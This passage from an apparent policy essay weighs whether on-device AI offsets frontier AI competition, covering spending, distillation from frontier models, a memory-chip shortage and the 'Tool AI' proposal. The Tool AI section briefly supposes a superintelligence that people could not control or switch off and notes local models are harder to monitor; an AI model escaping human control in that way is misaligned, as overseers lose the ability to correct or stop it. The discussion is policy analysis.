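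No comparable total for on-device AI seems to exist. Phone makers don't usually report what they spend on it, and the same chip may run a language model, improve photos and recognise speech. The phone market gives a rough sense of scale. The market-research firm IDC forecasts sales of 953 million smartphones in 2027 at an average price of $682, or about $650 billion. If 5 percent of that paid for AI chips and software, a share chosen only for illustration, AI on phones would receive about $32 billion a year, less than a third of the yearly commitments of a single frontier lab.

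Even heavy spending on on-device AI wouldn't show that money had moved away from the frontier, because many of the same companies work on both. Google trains Gemini and also releases the small Gemma models. Alibaba's Qwen3 models range from sizes that fit on a phone to the 235-billion-parameter model that Saad-Falcon and colleagues used as their standard for chat. Apple runs large models on its servers and small ones on its phones. When Google improves Gemma, it may be strengthening its position against OpenAI.

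Talent is just as hard to divide between small-device and frontier work. An engineer who learns to compress a model for a phone can use the same skill to make a data-centre model cheaper to run. There seems to be no count of researchers who have moved from frontier labs to small-device work, or the other way.

### What small models take from large ones

Apple's new AI models for phones are distilled from Gemini, so progress at a frontier lab improves a product that might otherwise look like an alternative to that lab's models.

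The Stanford group's OpenJarvis software runs a personal assistant on the user's own computer. To improve the assistant, a frontier model analyzes records of its work for repeated failures and proposes changes to its instructions, tools and settings, or to the local model itself. The software keeps only changes that don't make results worse on a separate test. The assistant then runs without the cloud, which gives the user more privacy and lower running costs, but improving it still required a frontier model.

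Better models also account for much of the recent progress in local AI. The measure that gives *Intelligence per Watt* its name is

intelligence per watt = share of queries answered correctly ÷ average power in watts

The accuracy of local AI per watt of power rose 5.3-fold between 2023 and 2025. Better models contributed a factor of 3.1 and better hardware a factor of 1.7. The best local model in 2025 came from OpenAI, a frontier lab. If frontier labs stopped work, people could keep using the small models they had downloaded, but these models would probably improve more slowly.

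This dependence mostly applies to small language models. The AI in hearing aids and medicine scanners can be built without copying a frontier model. Such narrow systems are therefore more independent of the labs, but they also compete with them less, because people don't choose between a hearing aid and a Claude subscription.

### Competition for memory chips

Companies that don't need the frontier labs' models still have to compete with data centres for memory chips. Phones and data centres both use DRAM, the working memory that holds a running model, and NAND flash, which stores files. IDC's *Global Memory Shortage Crisis* (December 2025) warned that demand from AI data centres was outstripping supply, and that the effects could last well into 2027.

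The shortage has since worsened. Phone shipments fell a record 22 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026). In its 2 December forecast, IDC estimated that long-term supply agreements and AI orders that are already fixed now take about half of available memory capacity, which raises costs for phone makers, as reported in 凤凰网's Chinese news article *14年来首次！2027年全球手机出货量跌破10亿部* (2026). IDC doesn't expect supply to ease before the second half of 2028.

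| IDC forecast | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Smartphone shipments | 1.09 billion (down 14.0%) | 953 million (down 12.6%) |
| Change in average price | up 28.7% | up 16.5% |

The two price rises compound to 50 percent. *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that they would bring the average phone price to $682. Part of this increase comes from cheap phones disappearing, which raises the average even if no other phone changes in price.

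The effect on cheap phones matters most for small-device AI. Companies shipped 533 million phones priced under $200 in 2025, and IDC expects only about 180 million in 2027, according to GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026). That fall of about 353 million is larger than the fall of about 314 million in the whole market. Shipments of phones costing $200 or more would therefore rise slightly, presumably in part because the prices of some cheaper models will have risen to $200 or more.

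The people who lose out include many of those the World Bank hopes to reach with small AI, since they need a phone to use it. IDC's figures are forecasts, and the outcome could be quite different, as IDC cut its 2027 figure for cheap phones from 285 million in a single revision, but the shortage has already reduced sales.

The memory shortage affects computers too. Hunt (2026), in *Think PC prices are bad now?*, reports that IDC expects PC shipments to fall another 11.2 percent in 2027. The best results in *Intelligence per Watt* came from a computer with an unusually large memory, and Saad-Falcon and colleagues acknowledge that higher memory prices could slow the spread of larger local models. Higher prices would have much less effect on a keyword spotter that fits in a few tens of kilobytes. The shortage therefore favours very small, narrow models and makes the general-purpose ones that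 might replace a chatbot more expensive to run at home.

So far, then, the competition among frontier labs has had a clearer effect on small devices than small devices have had on the competition.

### Tool AI as a safer goal

Anthony Aguirre and Max Tegmark, physicists who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argue that humanity should build "Tool AI", powerful systems that people control and use for chosen purposes, rather than superhuman replacements for people. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre argues against building AI that combines autonomy, generality and greater-than-human intelligence.

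The argument depends on whether people can control the AI. Aguirre told the podcast Clearer Thinking that a true superintelligence would be so much faster and more complex than people that they could no more control it than a fern could control General Motors. Its goals would have to be good for people, because nobody could make it obey. A tool avoids this problem if people can still direct it and switch it off. And if tools can supply most of what people want from AI, such as better medicine, a government gives up relatively little by stopping at tools.

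Tool AI can be large. A weather model that fills a data centre could qualify, since it is powerful but has only one purpose. Some of the AI that runs on small devices is also not tool AI in this sense. Saad-Falcon and colleagues describe a wave of personal agents designed to run on people's own hardware, some of them autonomous and fairly general, though not superhuman. They also warn that misuse is harder to monitor when a model runs locally. Small-device AI could therefore make some of the controls Aguirre wants harder to apply.

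The main objection to Tool AI as a counterweight is that useful narrow products don't stop anyone from building general ones. Suppose a company or a country gets a benefit T from narrow tools, and expects an additional benefit G, after costs, from a general superhuman system. It then compares

benefit with the general system = T + G

benefit without it = T

The difference is G, however large T is. Excellent hearing aids and fall detectors don't change the decision unless they reduce G. They could reduce it by meeting needs the general system would otherwise have met, which is the replacement claim again, or by using money and engineers the general system needs. The evidence for either effect is weak.

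Future of Life Institute's *Why we should build AI tools not AI replacements*, however, presents Aguirre's proposal as a combination of tools with legal liability, limits on access, external safeguards and international cooperation. Liability reduces G by making a dangerous system more expensive to build, and an enforced ban could make G negative. The tools are meant to make the rules easier to accept, because a government that agreed to a ban would still have T.

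This reply is reasonable, and working narrow products give it some support. But it succeeds only if governments believe that tools can deliver most of the benefits and that their rivals will also obey the rules. A blood pressure alert is poor evidence that narrow tools could match a superhuman system at discovering drugs. A government that fears a rival will build such a system in secret also has a reason to build one first, even if it would prefer that nobody did. Verifying compliance may therefore matter more to the argument than the quality of the tools.

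The World Bank's programme does not test this claim either, because it is aimed mainly at countries that couldn't afford to train a frontier model and so were never part of the competition.

### What an offset would look like

If local models were replacing frontier models, customers who adopted them would spend less on cloud AI in total instead of shifting it to harder work. If local models were drawing money away from frontier development, labs would cancel data centres and cite weak demand, or governments would move funds from frontier computing to narrow tools. If Tool AI were becoming a shared goal, countries would accept enforceable limits on general systems.

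Demand shows some signs of softening. The payments company Ramp tracks AI spending at more than 85,000 American businesses, and spending by the heaviest spenders peaked in July 2026, according to SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026). Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from 144 to 47 percent, and price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, as Nolan reports.

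Neither sign is clear evidence of a shift to small devices. The biggest spenders may have reached their budget limits, made their software more efficient or switched to a cheaper cloud model. Nolan suggests that the price cuts may reflect competition from other AI companies, which would make them a result of the frontier race. Anthropic's revenue still rose 47 percent in three months, from $11.6 billion to $17 billion, a rate that would more than quadruple it in a year.

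There also seems to be no documented case of a government moving public money from frontier AI to small-device AI. New spending on narrow tools would not prove such a shift, because a government can fund both.

Spending records like Ramp's could provide a better test. Researchers could compare companies that start using local models with similar companies that don't, and follow their cloud bills for a year or two. Local AI would be taking business from the cloud if the bills fell and stayed lower, but not if they recovered as employees found harder work for the frontier models.
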